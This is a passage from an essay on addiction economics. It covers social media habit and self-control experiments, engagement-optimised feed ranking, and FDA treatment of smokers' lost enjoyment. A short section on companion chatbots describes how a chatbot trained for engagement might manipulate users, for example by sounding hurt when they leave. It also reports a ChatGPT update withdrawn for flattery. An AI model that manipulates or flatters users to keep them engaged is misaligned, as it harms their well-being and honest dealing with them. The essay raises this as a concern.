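People may also overlook how a habit grows, or misjudge what they will want in the future. George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin coined the term "projection bias" for the tendency to choose as if future tastes will resemble present ones. For example, people are more likely to buy a convertible on a sunny day. A new user with projection bias would underestimate how much a month of scrolling will make them want to scroll. A heavy user might refuse to quit because they wrongly expect the craving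 to stay as strong as it is today.

### Cues that set off use

A person with present bias still compares the options but weighs them wrongly. Bernheim and Rangel (2004), in *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes*, assume that much of addicts' use is a mistake, made without any sensible comparison. In their model, past use makes people sensitive to cues, which can then trigger use they would otherwise reject. A former smoker might light a cigarette because he smells smoke in a bar, even though he had no wish to smoke when he walked in.

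Bernheim and Rangel also assume that addicts understand this weakness and manage it. The smoker may stop going to the bar, and someone who moves a social media app off the first screen of their phone may be doing much the same. In their model, the choices people make when no cue has triggered them show what they want, so we can use those choices to judge welfare. But an observer can't easily tell which choices those are. If Ruth opens the feed after a notification, she may be reacting to the cue, or she may have been looking forward to it all day.

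### Wanting without liking

Brain research supports the idea that people can pursue things for reasons other than enjoyment. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) distinguishes liking, the pleasure something gives, from "wanting", an urge towards it. Cues often trigger this urge, and people may not be conscious of it. In the economists' terms, liking is close to experienced utility, and "wanting" contributes to decision utility.

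The distinction came from experiments on rats, which lick their lips when they taste something sweet, much as human babies do. Rats that had lost 98–99% of the brain chemical dopamine in the relevant areas never ate or drank voluntarily, but they still licked their lips when researchers put a sweet solution in their mouths. This was evidence against the earlier view that dopamine produced the pleasure of a sweet taste. When researchers stimulated the dopamine system, rats pursued food more eagerly but showed no sign of liking it more.

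Parkinson's disease provides similar evidence about people. It depletes dopamine, yet patients rate the taste of milkshakes normally. Some drugs for the disease stimulate dopamine receptors directly, and up to 45% of patients who take them may develop strong new urges, which can lead to compulsive gambling, shopping or internet use.

Robinson and Berridge argue that repeated drug use makes the wanting system more sensitive in vulnerable people, and that the change can last for years. Liking may fall or stay the same. In a ten-year study of drinkers, those who developed alcohol use disorder came to want alcohol more, while their liking for it remained high and stable. In an experiment, cocaine users chose between a button that delivered saline and one that delivered a dose of cocaine too small for them to feel. They insisted that both buttons were worthless, but they pressed the cocaine button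 more often. An economist who saw only those presses would infer that the users preferred the cocaine, even though they felt nothing from it.

### Do the findings on drugs apply to apps?

Robinson and Berridge devised their theory to explain drug addiction. They now believe that some people can become sensitised to an activity without taking drugs, and they cite scans showing that the brains of people with gambling, eating and sexual problems react unusually strongly to related cues. These scans make a similar process plausible in heavy users of social media, but they aren't direct evidence of it.

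One reason to expect a weaker effect from apps is that amphetamine and cocaine act on the dopamine system chemically, whereas an app can affect it only through what the user sees and does. According to *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, wanting normally depends on how rewarding something is, and the exceptions often involve artificial interference with dopamine.

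Wadsley and Ihssen (2022), in *The roles of implicit approach motivation and explicit reward*, looked for automatic wanting among 411 people aged 18 to 30. Participants pressed one key to move towards an app's logo and another to move away from it. Social media logos attracted them more strongly than logos for apps such as Maps and Weather. Two smaller studies had disagreed about whether this pull is stronger in people who have trouble controlling their use. Here, those with the strongest pull checked social media more often but didn't report more problematic use. Conscious urges were a better guide to problematic use than automatic reactions. The automatic pull therefore seems to be common among young users, and it doesn't identify those who are addicted.

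A survey of 749 people produced results closer to the theory. *The Role of Impulsivity and Reward Deficiency in “Liking” and “Wanting”* (File, Bőthe and colleagues, 2022) covered four kinds of substance and ten activities, including social media. Wanting increased with the severity of people's use, while liking did not change. But the survey measured wanting by asking people how much willpower they would need to resist, and only for things they had already said they did too much. People who think they overdo an activity will probably say it is hard to resist, whatever is happening in their brains. The analysis also combined social media with activities as different as gambling and overwork.

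### Paying people to cut back, and letting them set limits

The best evidence about apps comes from *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021), an experiment run from March to July 2020 with about 2,000 American adults who had Android phones. Participants installed an app that measured their screen time directly. The experiment focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which together took up an average of 153 minutes a day at the start. In the first survey, 42% of participants said they used their phones the right amount, and almost all the rest said they used them too much.

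The researchers offered a randomly chosen quarter of participants $50 for each hour they cut from their average daily use of the six apps over three weeks, up to $150. This works out to $2.50 for each hour of use avoided. These participants learned about the bonus three weeks before it began.

A separate random draw let 60% of participants set daily time limits on their apps. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, so nobody could raise one in a moment of temptation. When they reached a limit, some people could extend their time at once, some had to wait up to 20 minutes, and others couldn't extend it at all. Setting limits was optional, and participants earned nothing for doing it.

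| What the researchers did | What it helps to identify | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Paid people to cut use for three weeks | How strongly use responds to a price | 56 minutes a day less (39%) |
| Kept recording after the payments stopped | Habit formation | 19 minutes less in the next three weeks, then 12 |
| Announced the bonus three weeks early | Whether people act on a habit they foresee | 5 minutes less before it began, mostly in the first half of the wait |
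| Let people set limits | Self-control problems | 22 minutes less (16%) over twelve weeks |
| Asked people without either to predict their use | Naivety about self-control | Predictions 6 minutes too low (4%) |

The early announcement resembles the test of rational addiction with future taxes, because paying people not to use an app in effect puts a price on using it. In the researchers' model, fully forward-looking users would have cut their use by about 16 minutes a day before the bonus began. In the second half of the waiting period, participants cut theirs by only 2 minutes a day. Yet they predicted quite accurately that the bonus would go on affecting them after it ended, so they knew about the habit but took almost no account of it when deciding how much to use their phones. Smokers seem to look further ahead, perhaps because they are used to paying for cigarettes, while the participants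 had never been charged for time on Facebook.

The limits are even harder to reconcile with rational addiction. About 89% of those who could set limits chose ones that would have restricted their earlier use, and 78% still had such limits in the final three weeks. On average, people would give up $4.20 to keep the feature for another three weeks. Part of its value may have been practical, since the app warned them five minutes and one minute before time ran out, and a rational person can lose track of time. But 24% said they wanted the bonus as an incentive to use their phones less, even if it might earn them less than a fixed payment, and people with a consistent plan wouldn't need that incentive.

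### How 22 minutes becomes 31% of use

The limits reduced use by 16%. To estimate how much use self-control problems cause in the long run, Allcott and colleagues combined that result with the evidence on habits. In their model, people act at the moment of use as if each hour were worth more to them than they think it is when planning ahead. The extra amount is temptation. The calculation has three steps:

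1. Assume that the limits removed all temptation. In the first three weeks they reduced use by 24.3 minutes a day, so that is the direct effect of temptation.
2. Add the effect of habit. The way the bonus effect faded, from 56 minutes to 19 and then 12, implies that each minute less of regular use eventually lowers demand by about another 0.49 minutes. That reduction lowers demand again, and so on. The total is 24.3 ÷ (1 − 0.49), or about 48 minutes.
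3. Divide by the 153 minutes that people spent on the apps at the start, which gives 31%.

The first step probably makes the estimate too low, because many people could override their limits and must have given in to some temptation. Most of the alternative methods produced larger estimates, and adjusting the sample to look more like the American population did too.

The second step is more doubtful. The reduction in use from the limits shrank slightly over time, to 19 minutes in the last week. If habit doubles the effect over time, the reduction should have grown as people's habits weakened. The researchers suggest that people's motivation to use the limits may have faded, or that habits respond differently to limits and to payments. Use fell by 16% in the experiment, and the rest of the 31% depends on the model.

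People outside an experiment might also gain less from limits. The surveys guided participants through setting them, and only 5% of the people who took the first survey were already using an app to limit their phone use. And roughly half of the time that limits freed up went to other apps on the same phone.

### Is "addiction" the right word?

Allcott and colleagues define addiction as habit formation combined with self-control problems. Becker and Murphy require only habit formation, so their examples of addictions include jogging, music and religion. Neither definition requires the activity to do serious harm.

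Psychiatrists apply a stricter standard for addiction. Their main American manual, the DSM-5, lists gambling disorder, in which people struggle to control their gambling and continue despite harm. It doesn't list social media addiction, and neither does the World Health Organization's classification of diseases. *Relationships between Depression, Fear of Missing Out and Social Media Addiction* adds that researchers use labels such as "excessive", "pathological" and "problematic" use without agreeing on the terms.

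Questionnaires can make the problem look more widespread than it is. In the 2020 experiment, 84% of participants often or always had at least one sign of moderate addiction. Over 70% checked their phone as soon as they woke up, which was the most common sign, but many people use their phone as an alarm clock. Some 41% reported at least one of the more serious signs, such as losing sleep or failing to cut down.

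In *Digital addiction*, a brief published in June, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) still conclude that many people are addicted to social media and that self-control problems account for about a third of use. Their data show that many people use these apps more than they would choose to in advance, and that the excess is partly habitual. Whether that amounts to addiction depends on how much harm the word implies.

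### The other two-thirds

The researchers estimate that people with perfect self-control would still have spent about 105 minutes a day on the six apps. The time due to self-control problems varies widely, from less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants (26% in the earlier paper) to more than 100 minutes for 13%, according to the 2026 brief by Allcott and colleagues. They acknowledge that short videos have become much more popular since 2020, so the figures may be different now. The experiment also included nobody under 18, and young people may be less aware of their own self-control problems.

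The remaining time isn't necessarily good for people. The experiment compares what they do with what they would choose in advance, and some may choose badly in advance. Owen, who contentedly watches videos for four hours every evening, has no self-control problem by this measure and would set no limits. The model also omits social pressure, so someone who plans to spend an hour on Instagram only because all her friends are there would count as using it exactly as much as she wants.

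People can apparently give up an hour of phone use they disapprove of and feel about the same. Neither the bonus nor the limits clearly changed happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. The bonus raised an overall index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly through better concentration and less distraction, but this increase was no longer significant at the 5% level after Allcott and colleagues adjusted for the number of outcomes they tested.

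The estimated loss per person is also small in money. The bonus results imply that temptation makes an hour on the apps seem worth $1.09 more in the moment than it does in advance. The loss rises from almost nothing for the first of the 24.3 excess minutes to the full $1.09 an hour for the last, so it averages half that rate. This comes to 22 cents a day, or $4.62 over three weeks. The brief estimates a total loss of about $20.3 billion a year for 254 million American users.

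Allcott and colleagues compare this loss with estimates that a single platform gives Americans $50 billion to over $300 billion of consumer surplus a year. They conclude that people can overuse social media and still benefit from it overall. That may be true, but the estimate of the loss leaves out any lasting effect of the habit on people's lives, which the experiment couldn't measure. The surplus is also probably too high wherever it depends on the prices people demand for leaving a platform while everyone else stays.

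## Why does designing a product to hold attention widen the gap?

The estimate that self-control problems cause about a third of social media use treats the apps' design as fixed. But companies choose what goes into a feed and how easy it is to leave, and they judge those choices largely by how much people use the product. A change that makes an app harder to put down will look like an improvement by that measure, whether or not anyone intended that effect.

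### How a feed chooses what comes next

Social media companies earn most of their money from advertising. ProMarket's *how toxic content drives user engagement on social media* (2025) explains that they therefore need people to view or click on as many advertisements as possible, which gives them a reason to show whatever keeps people on the platform.

When someone opens a feed, software predicts how they will respond to each available post and ranks the posts. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports that in April 2023 Twitter (now X) predicted ten kinds of response, including replying to a tweet and lingering on it for at least two minutes. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which draws on a workshop with specialists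 from seven platforms, describes the core of a typical ranking as a weighted sum of such predictions, often with hundreds of further adjustments.

Suppose a feed chooses Ruth's next video by predicted viewing time alone. She might keep watching a video because she finds it worthwhile, or because she is waiting for a promised revelation that never comes.

| Video | Minutes she finds worthwhile | Minutes from pull alone | Predicted viewing time |
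|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity quarrel | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Bicycle repair | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| A friend's holiday | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Car park announcement | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The software ranks the videos using only the last column, so it puts the quarrel first. The ranking is still somewhat useful, since it puts the bicycle second and the car park last. The mistake is in which video comes first, and a pool of a million videos will contain some with far more pull than this quarrel.

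The same selection happens again when the company changes the product. It typically tries a change on a random group of users for a week or two, and is more likely to keep it if use goes up. People who make posts also learn what gets attention. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Facebook found in 2019 that people abroad, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran many of the most popular American pages and groups for Christians, African Americans and Native Americans. They mainly copied material that had already drawn a strong response. The company and the people who post can therefore lead Ruth to waste her evening without intending to.

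Facebook's internal findings fit this pattern. In 2020 the company asked users whether particular posts were good or bad for the world. For the 1–2% of posts that reached the most people, users were more likely than usual to answer "bad" and less likely to answer "good". The question was not about whether users themselves benefited. But in 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, wrote that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking the rules, even when they say afterwards that they don't like them.

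Ranking by predicted engagement increases use. When researchers gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Later refinements to ranking add less. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) reports that at Netflix, which relies mainly on subscriptions, about two months of improvements to recommendations raised the number of days on which people played something by 0.21%. It also cites an estimate that going back to the main method used ten years ago would cut those days by 4%.

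### A reflective self and an impulsive self

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) imagine a company that wants only to make its users better off but can observe only what they do. This sets aside profit, the obvious explanation for why a company's feed would waste people's time.

In their model, a user looks at one item after another and has two selves. The reflective self, which they call system 2, thinks ahead. The impulsive self, system 1, reacts to the item in front of it. Four quantities matter:

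- v̄ is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- W is what the reflective self would get by spending the same time on something else.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- p is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self, in which case the user goes straight on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

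A session has two phases. In the first, the reflective self is interested. This lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each brings a net gain of v̄ − W. In the second, the reflective self has had enough, but the user can't leave until an item fails to appeal to the impulsive self. That takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each costs W, because the user gets nothing from it and gives up the alternative. The expected net value of a session, E[S], and its expected length, E[T], are therefore

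E[S] = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

E[T] = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If the first expression is negative, the user stays away and both values are zero.

Suppose a video is worth 3 to Ruth, her alternative is worth 1, and p and q are both 0.8. She wants five videos and watches nine. Her net value is (3 − 1) × 5 − 4 × 1 = 6. The table shows what happens when the company changes the videos.

| Change | p | q | Videos watched, E[T] | Net value, E[S] |
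|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| Videos are harder to stop watching | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| Videos stay interesting for longer | 0.8 | 0.9 | 14 | 16 |
| Videos are harder still to stop watching | 0.92 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

Raising either p or q to 0.9 lengthens the average session from nine videos to fourteen, but raising p removes most of the value Ruth gets from the app, while raising q more than doubles it. In the last row, a session would leave her 1.5 worse off than her alternative, so she deletes the app. A company that kept raising p would see use climb steadily until its heaviest users suddenly quit. In this example, sessions are longest when p is about 0.91, the point where Ruth's net value reaches zero.

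The company mistakenly infers what people want from how much they use the product. Similarly, a host may refill an empty bowl of crisps out of kindness when the guest who emptied it was hoping someone would take it away. A charity that relied on the same data would make the same mistake.

Moreishness isn't always bad, because it can come with things people value. Suppose that v̄ = 3 + p, so the more compelling videos are also better. With q still at 0.8, Ruth's net value rises from 10 when p is zero to about 11.5 when p is 0.55, and then falls. Engagement can also mislead when nobody is acting on impulse. Someone who needs to fix a bicycle will watch all eight parts of a tutorial that could have been one short video. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the most engaging content can differ from the best only if it is more moreish, or if it holds people's interest for longer while giving them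 less per item.

The model counts only the reflective self's gains and losses, so it measures something close to considered welfare. If Ruth laughs at the videos she watches after she has had enough, the model gives that enjoyment no value. A hedonist would include it. If each of those videos gives her pleasure worth 0.5, her net value falls from 8 to 5.5 when p rises from 0.8 to 0.9, instead of from 6 to 1. The harm is smaller, but it would disappear only if the extra videos were at least as good as what she would otherwise be doing.

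The model also makes the optimistic assumption that people correctly judge whether opening the app is worthwhile on average, so nobody in it can be worse off for being a user. In practice, someone who underestimates their own weakness could be worse off. If all of Ruth's friends are on the app, the walk may no longer be available, in which case W is low partly because of the app.

### Asking people about the posts they get

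Milli and colleagues tested whether Twitter's ranking selected tweets that people wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the ranking had chosen for each person. The researchers also obtained the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then judged all of these tweets in random order, saying how each one made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

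The table compares the ranked tweets with the recent ones, in standard deviations.

| Participants' answers | Difference for ranked tweets |
|---|---|
| Wanted to see tweets like this (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Wanted to see tweets like this (political tweets) | −0.18 |
| Felt happy | +0.12 |
| Felt angry | +0.27 |
| Thought the author was angry | +0.47 |
| Felt better about their political opponents | −0.17 |

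The ranking did slightly better overall than a simple list of recent tweets, but worse on politics. It also made people both happier and angrier. The researchers had expected less anger because they assumed a company would keep whatever put people in a good mood, so that they would return. If the study had measured only happiness, the ranking would have looked like a modest success.

The improvement in ratings is small, but the increase in use is large. Cunningham and colleagues cite a paper on users whom Twitter had kept on a chronological feed since 2016. These users saw about 38% fewer tweets a day than other users. The figures for ratings and use come from different studies and have different units, so they can't be compared directly. But they are hard to reconcile with the idea that people use a ranked feed more only because they like its contents that much better.

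Milli and colleagues also built a feed for each person from the ten tweets that person rated highest out of about twenty. It was happier, less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's feed. But it was less partisan almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents, and less hostile almost entirely because it had fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Choosing tweets by people's stated preferences can therefore cause its own problems, although a larger pool might have offered more civil tweets from opponents. The study also captured only one moment for each person, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

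In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) gave young adults one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight posts and react as they normally would. The participants then divided ten coins among eight different posts to show how much of each kind they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources, but showed no such preference while scrolling.

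This study can't establish how common the gap is. The final sample was 20 people aged 19 to 24, and the researchers excluded four people who had shown no gap because they wanted to interview people who had one. In the interviews, participants arranged posts for an imaginary user, and their feeds resembled a ranking by likes and comments even less than random orderings did. But people may choose more serious news for a stranger than they would want for themselves.

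### Endless scrolling, autoplay and notifications

A reader who reaches the last page of a newspaper has to decide what to do next. An endless feed removes that moment by loading more posts as the user approaches the bottom, and autoplay starts another video unless the viewer intervenes. In the model, both features raise p without changing the content, because they give the reflective self fewer chances to take over. Notifications prompt people to open an app when they might not otherwise have thought of it.

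People notice some of these effects. Lukoff, Liao and colleagues (2021), in *How the Design of YouTube Influences User Sense of Agency*, surveyed 120 American YouTube users. Autoplay and recommendations mostly made them feel less in control, while search and playlists made them feel more in control. In separate design sessions with 13 people, participants preferred more control when they had come to YouTube for something specific. These answers describe how people feel about the features, but don't measure how much longer the features keep them watching.

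Experiments on video recommendations come closer to measuring that. *WatchLens* (2026) describes a study that kept the main feed, the pool of videos and the interface the same, and changed only how the software chose recommendations on the page where a video plays. People watched for longer when the software recommended similar videos. The largest relative increase was in total viewing time per session, because people were also more likely to go on to watch another video.

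Removing recommendations doesn't necessarily reduce use, though. *SwitchTube* (2026) compared three versions of an app built for watching YouTube videos: one with recommendations, one without, and one that let users switch. People were expected to spend the least time in the version without recommendations, but they spent the most time there. They started fewer videos than in the version with recommendations and stayed with each one longer. Engagement and value may have risen together here, because people were watching what they had come for. But the app probably accounted for only a fraction of their viewing, since they typically spent 87 minutes a day on YouTube on their phones.

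Autoplay and notifications also get some of their effect from being on by default. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Meta document about the default for another feature, the number of likes shown under a post. When users had to choose to hide the count, 0.72% did so, compared with 35% who left it hidden when Meta hid it by default. According to other Meta documents, young users rarely changed their settings, and some found trying to change their notifications overwhelming. A company can therefore offer an off switch for almost anything without reducing use much.

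Kleinberg and colleagues suggest a test that uses the opposite kind of feature, an occasional reminder in the feed to take a break. People who are still interested will carry on, and people who are there only on impulse will have a chance to leave. If many users left at the reminder, the company would learn that its content was moreish without having to ask them.

### Why companies still rely on engagement

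Engagement data cost little to collect, and every visit produces more. They are also hard for users to fake out of vanity. Anyone can say in a survey that they like documentaries, but few people will watch a two-hour one just to look good. Outsiders can manipulate the figures more easily, as the people running pages from Kosovo did.

Engagement often does reflect real interest, and some measures reflect it better than others. In 2012 YouTube began ranking videos by viewing time as well as clicks. Clicks fell at first, but in the long run more people kept coming back. A misleading picture can get someone to click on a video, but is less likely to keep them watching for twenty minutes. Participants in the workshop also found that actions requiring effort, such as writing a long comment or saving a post, were better signs that someone would keep using a platform. Kleinberg and colleagues prove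 that maximising engagement is close to the best policy for users when no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. A crossword app might meet these conditions.

A chronological feed isn't obviously better for people either. When Facebook and Instagram users got one in 2020, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. The usual ranking also included measures of quality, so this result doesn't show that ranking by engagement alone would have kept those sources out.

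Only a tiny fraction of users answer surveys, and only about a tiny fraction of posts, so a company has to predict the missing answers. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between its predictions and people's real answers, so the predictions explained only about 4% of the variation. People also rate generously. When platforms asked for ratings out of five, they got mostly fours and fives, and "worth your time" proved an easy standard to meet. YouTube responded with a scale that rose through "extremely good" to "absolutely outstanding".

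The wording of a question can also change the answers, so a company can choose the question that suits it. According to former Facebook employees, the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. That choice may have had merit, but it wasn't a neutral attempt to find out what users wanted.

### Ranking by something else

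Most platforms already mix engagement with other signals, and some of the results suggest that short experiments exaggerate how much engagement this loses. YouTube once lowered the ranking of videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-like. Viewing time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. Facebook removed some quality measures, such as penalties for clickbait, from the feeds of a random group of users. These users were more active by most measures after a month, but less active after two years. A company that judged either change after two weeks would have been wrong even about its effect on long-term use.

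Direct feedback can improve what people see. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook used predicted answers to its "worth your time" question to rank political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. In 2022 it began testing a ranking that gave weight to small signs of dislike, such as clicking a cross to dismiss a post. People's ratings of whether posts were worth their time rose by 3.3%, and inflammatory posts that had spread widely became 8–10% less common.

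Asking people about feeds as a whole also seems to help. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants compared an ordinary feed with one based on an interview about what they wanted. They preferred the interview-based feed in 48% of comparisons and the ordinary one in 29%, and had no preference in the remaining 23%. When people described what they wanted in a structured form instead, they showed no reliable preference for the resulting feed.

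Improvements in well-being are much harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to ranking usually move broad measures such as life satisfaction by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about changes meant to promote "meaningful social interaction", and found no difference in well-being. When Instagram hid the number of likes, reports of unfavourable comparison with others fell by 2%, but well-being didn't change. This may mean that the contents of a feed matter less to people's lives than the time it takes up. Leaving Facebook completely improved emotional state by only about 0.06 standard deviations, so rearranging its posts is unlikely to do much more.

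The largest independent test is *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026). It used a browser extension to compare ways of ranking the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of 9,386 people for up to six months around the 2024 US presidential election. Participants kept the platforms' own ranking or got one of five alternatives. One alternative promoted posts that showed qualities such as compassion and curiosity, and demoted insults and outrage. Another added news from 95 credible outlets.

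Together, the alternatives reduced hostility between Democrats and Republicans by 0.027 standard deviations. They lowered active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but raised it by 0.32 minutes on X. So X's ranking was apparently not maximising use, at least on computers, and some changes might cost a company nothing. But people also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (−0.038 standard deviations), and the alternatives had no effect on well-being. The added news and the posts that challenged political stereotypes caused most of the decline in experience. The version that promoted constructive posts and demoted hostile ones reduced hostility between the parties without a clear decline in experience.

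These rankings were designed to improve politics, so they don't test how well a feed could serve its users' own interests. They do show that a feed can become better for society but slightly less pleasant for its readers. This trade-off may be avoidable. Northwestern University (2026) reports that in a two-month comparison of three feeds, reducing the influence of extreme and very frequent posters cut exposure to toxic content without reducing people's enjoyment.

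Another approach keeps behavioural data but looks at a different behaviour. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, in *System-2 Recommenders*, propose to infer what people value from whether they come back. They assume that each visit raises the chance of another in two ways, through an impulsive pull that fades quickly and a reflective one that fades slowly. The rate at which a user returns at time t is

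λ(t) = μ + Σ [α₁β₁e^(−β₁(t − t′)) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂(t − t′))]

The sum covers all past visits, each at a time t′, and μ is the rate at which the user would visit without any pull from past visits. The α terms are the strengths of each pull after a visit and depend on what the user saw. The β terms are the rates at which each pull fades, with β₁ larger than β₂.

Suppose the impulsive pull halves every day and the reflective pull every 30 days. A week after a visit, less than 1% of the impulsive pull remains, compared with 85% of the reflective pull. If Ruth keeps returning a week or more after watching bicycle repairs, but only within a day of watching quarrels, the software can infer that she values watching the repairs. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, enough data would separate the two pulls. In simulations, their method gave users much more value than ranking by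 engagement.

But they tested it only on artificial data generated from a model of this kind. They also acknowledge that it leaves out long-term addiction. The method would count a smoker's daily visits to the tobacconist over forty years as strong evidence of reflective value. It would make the same mistake about students who keep returning to Instagram because everyone else is there. Return visits are probably a better guide to value than viewing time for people who can easily stay away, so they are least reliable for the users who most need protection.

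### Chatbots for company

Chatbots that people use for company could widen the gap further, because a chatbot writes each reply for one person, while a feed can only choose among existing posts. Kleinberg and colleagues compare a feed to a party host who can engineer every crisp to make guests eat more, and the comparison fits a chatbot even better. If a developer trained a chatbot to lengthen conversations, it might learn to end every reply with a question, or to sound hurt when the user says goodnight. From its records, the developer could not tell a long talk that comforted someone from one they found awkward to end.

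Asking users to rate replies is only a partial fix, because people like to hear that they are right. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because it was too flattering, and said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Those ratings record whether someone liked a reply when they read it. A lonely man might give every reply a thumbs-up for a year, grow attached to the chatbot and stop calling his brother. To find out whether he was better off, a trial would have to measure his enjoyment, attachment and well-being separately, and compare him with someone who had spent the year without the chatbot.

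## How have regulators counted the pleasure of smoking?

Governments rarely have a trial like that when they decide whether to restrict a product. For cigarettes, US officials estimated how much enjoyment smokers would lose and subtracted it from the value of better health. They took off about half of that value in 2011 and 70% in 2014. Some economists thought they should have taken off nothing, and others thought even 70% might be too little.

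### Why a health agency put a price on enjoyment

Since 1993, US federal agencies have had to set out the costs and benefits of major regulations, including any that affect the economy by $100 million or more a year. Economists normally count lost consumer surplus as a cost in these analyses. A rule that stops people from buying something they enjoy therefore has a cost, even if it makes them healthier.

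*Tobacco Regulation and Cost-Benefit Analysis* (Levy, Norton and Smith, 2016) traces how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treated smokers' lost enjoyment. In 1995 the agency tried to restrict minors' access to cigarettes and counted no lost enjoyment, because adults would still be free to smoke. The Supreme Court ruled that the FDA had no authority over cigarettes. Congress granted that authority in 2009 and told the agency to require graphic warnings on packs.

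When the FDA proposed the warnings in November 2010, it estimated what better health would be worth to the people the warnings kept from smoking, then halved the figure. It called the deduction the "Cutler adjustment factor", after the economist David Cutler. A coalition of health groups called the idea of a deduction "wholly improper and inappropriate", and an expert hired by the tobacco industry called the method arbitrary.

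In the final rule of June 2011, the FDA expected the warnings to reduce the number of smokers by 213,000 in 2013. It put the costs at $29 million a year and the benefits at about $630 million, counting only health gains "over and above what smokers give up". The agency also tried inferring the value of quitting from what smokers pay for programmes that help them quit. According to Levy and colleagues, this method put the benefits below the FDA's upper estimate of the costs. The choice of method could therefore decide whether a rule appeared worthwhile.

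A federal court blocked the warnings in 2012 because it held that the FDA had not shown they would reduce smoking. The court therefore never considered how to count lost pleasure.

### The surplus on an $8 pack

Suppose Sam would pay up to $9 for a pack of cigarettes that costs $8. Each pack does $5 worth of harm to his future health, and he ignores all of it. Judged by his choices alone, he gets a surplus of $1 per pack, but counting the harm as well turns this into a loss of $4.

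The result changes if Sam had already allowed for some of the harm when he settled on $9. If he had allowed for all of it, the smoking itself must be worth $14 to him, because he would still pay $9 after subtracting $5 for the harm. The table shows four versions of Sam, all of whom would pay $9.

| Share of the $5 harm that Sam ignores | Value of the smoking itself | True gain or loss per pack | Share of the health gain cancelled if he stops |
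|---|---|---|---|
| All | $9 | −$4 | 20% |
| Half | $11.50 | −$1.50 | 70% |
| One-fifth | $13 | $0 | 100% |
| None | $14 | +$1 | 120% |

The last column shows what economists in this dispute call the offset. If the first Sam stops smoking, he gives up smoking worth $9 to him and saves $8, so he loses $1 of surplus and gains $5 of health. The offset is $1 out of $5, or 20%. The last Sam loses $6 of surplus for the same $5 of health, so stopping him makes him worse off.

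All four buy the same pack at the same price, so a regulator can't use sales figures to tell them apart. But they respond differently to information. Levy and colleagues point out that accurate facts that are already public can't change the behaviour of someone who is rational and fully informed. So anyone who expects a warning to work by informing smokers is assuming that some smokers, unlike the last Sam, are not both rational and fully informed.

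### Where the 50% and the 70% came from

*Retrospective and Prospective Benefit-Cost Analyses of U.S. Anti-Smoking Policies* (Jin, Kenkel and colleagues, 2015) traces a simple geometric justification for the 50% to Cutler. Suppose many smokers ignore the whole $5, and the most they would pay for a pack is spread evenly from $8 upwards. An ideal policy would make them all take the harm into account, so everyone who would have paid less than $13 would stop. Their losses would range from almost nothing, for those who would have paid just over $8, to almost $5, for those who would have paid nearly $13. The average loss would be $2.50, half of the health gain.

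For other policies the share is different. Levy and colleagues show that if a tax of t is what discourages people, and they ignore harm of b per pack, the offset is

t/(2b)

With b at $5, a $1 tax has an offset of 10%, because it deters only people who barely wanted the pack. The offset rises to 50% for a $5 tax and 100% for a $10 tax. A tax above $10 would leave smokers worse off than no tax. So no single offset can be right for every regulation, even if all smokers are alike.

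The formula assumes that demand falls in a straight line as the price rises. If demand instead follows the curve that empirical researchers usually assume, the lost surplus could be about a third smaller for a policy that halves smoking. The formula also assumes that people ignore all the harm. If they ignore only $3 of the $5 and a policy corrects exactly that mistake, the offset is 70%.

In 2011 the FDA replaced its single figure with a range that started at 10%. The upper end was 93% according to Levy and colleagues, or 99% according to Jin and colleagues. The agency used the midpoint for its main estimate, so the deduction was still about half.

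In April 2014, the FDA proposed to extend its authority to products such as cigars and e-cigarettes. Its analysis applied the 70% offset, counting only 30% of the estimated health benefits. Song, Brown and Glantz (2014), in *Comment on the Inappropriate Application of a Consumer Surplus Discount*, objected that the FDA had not explained the increase. They suspected that the higher figure came from three government economists, Elizabeth Ashley, Clark Nardinelli and Rosemarie Lavaty, who had estimated the offset at two-thirds or more.

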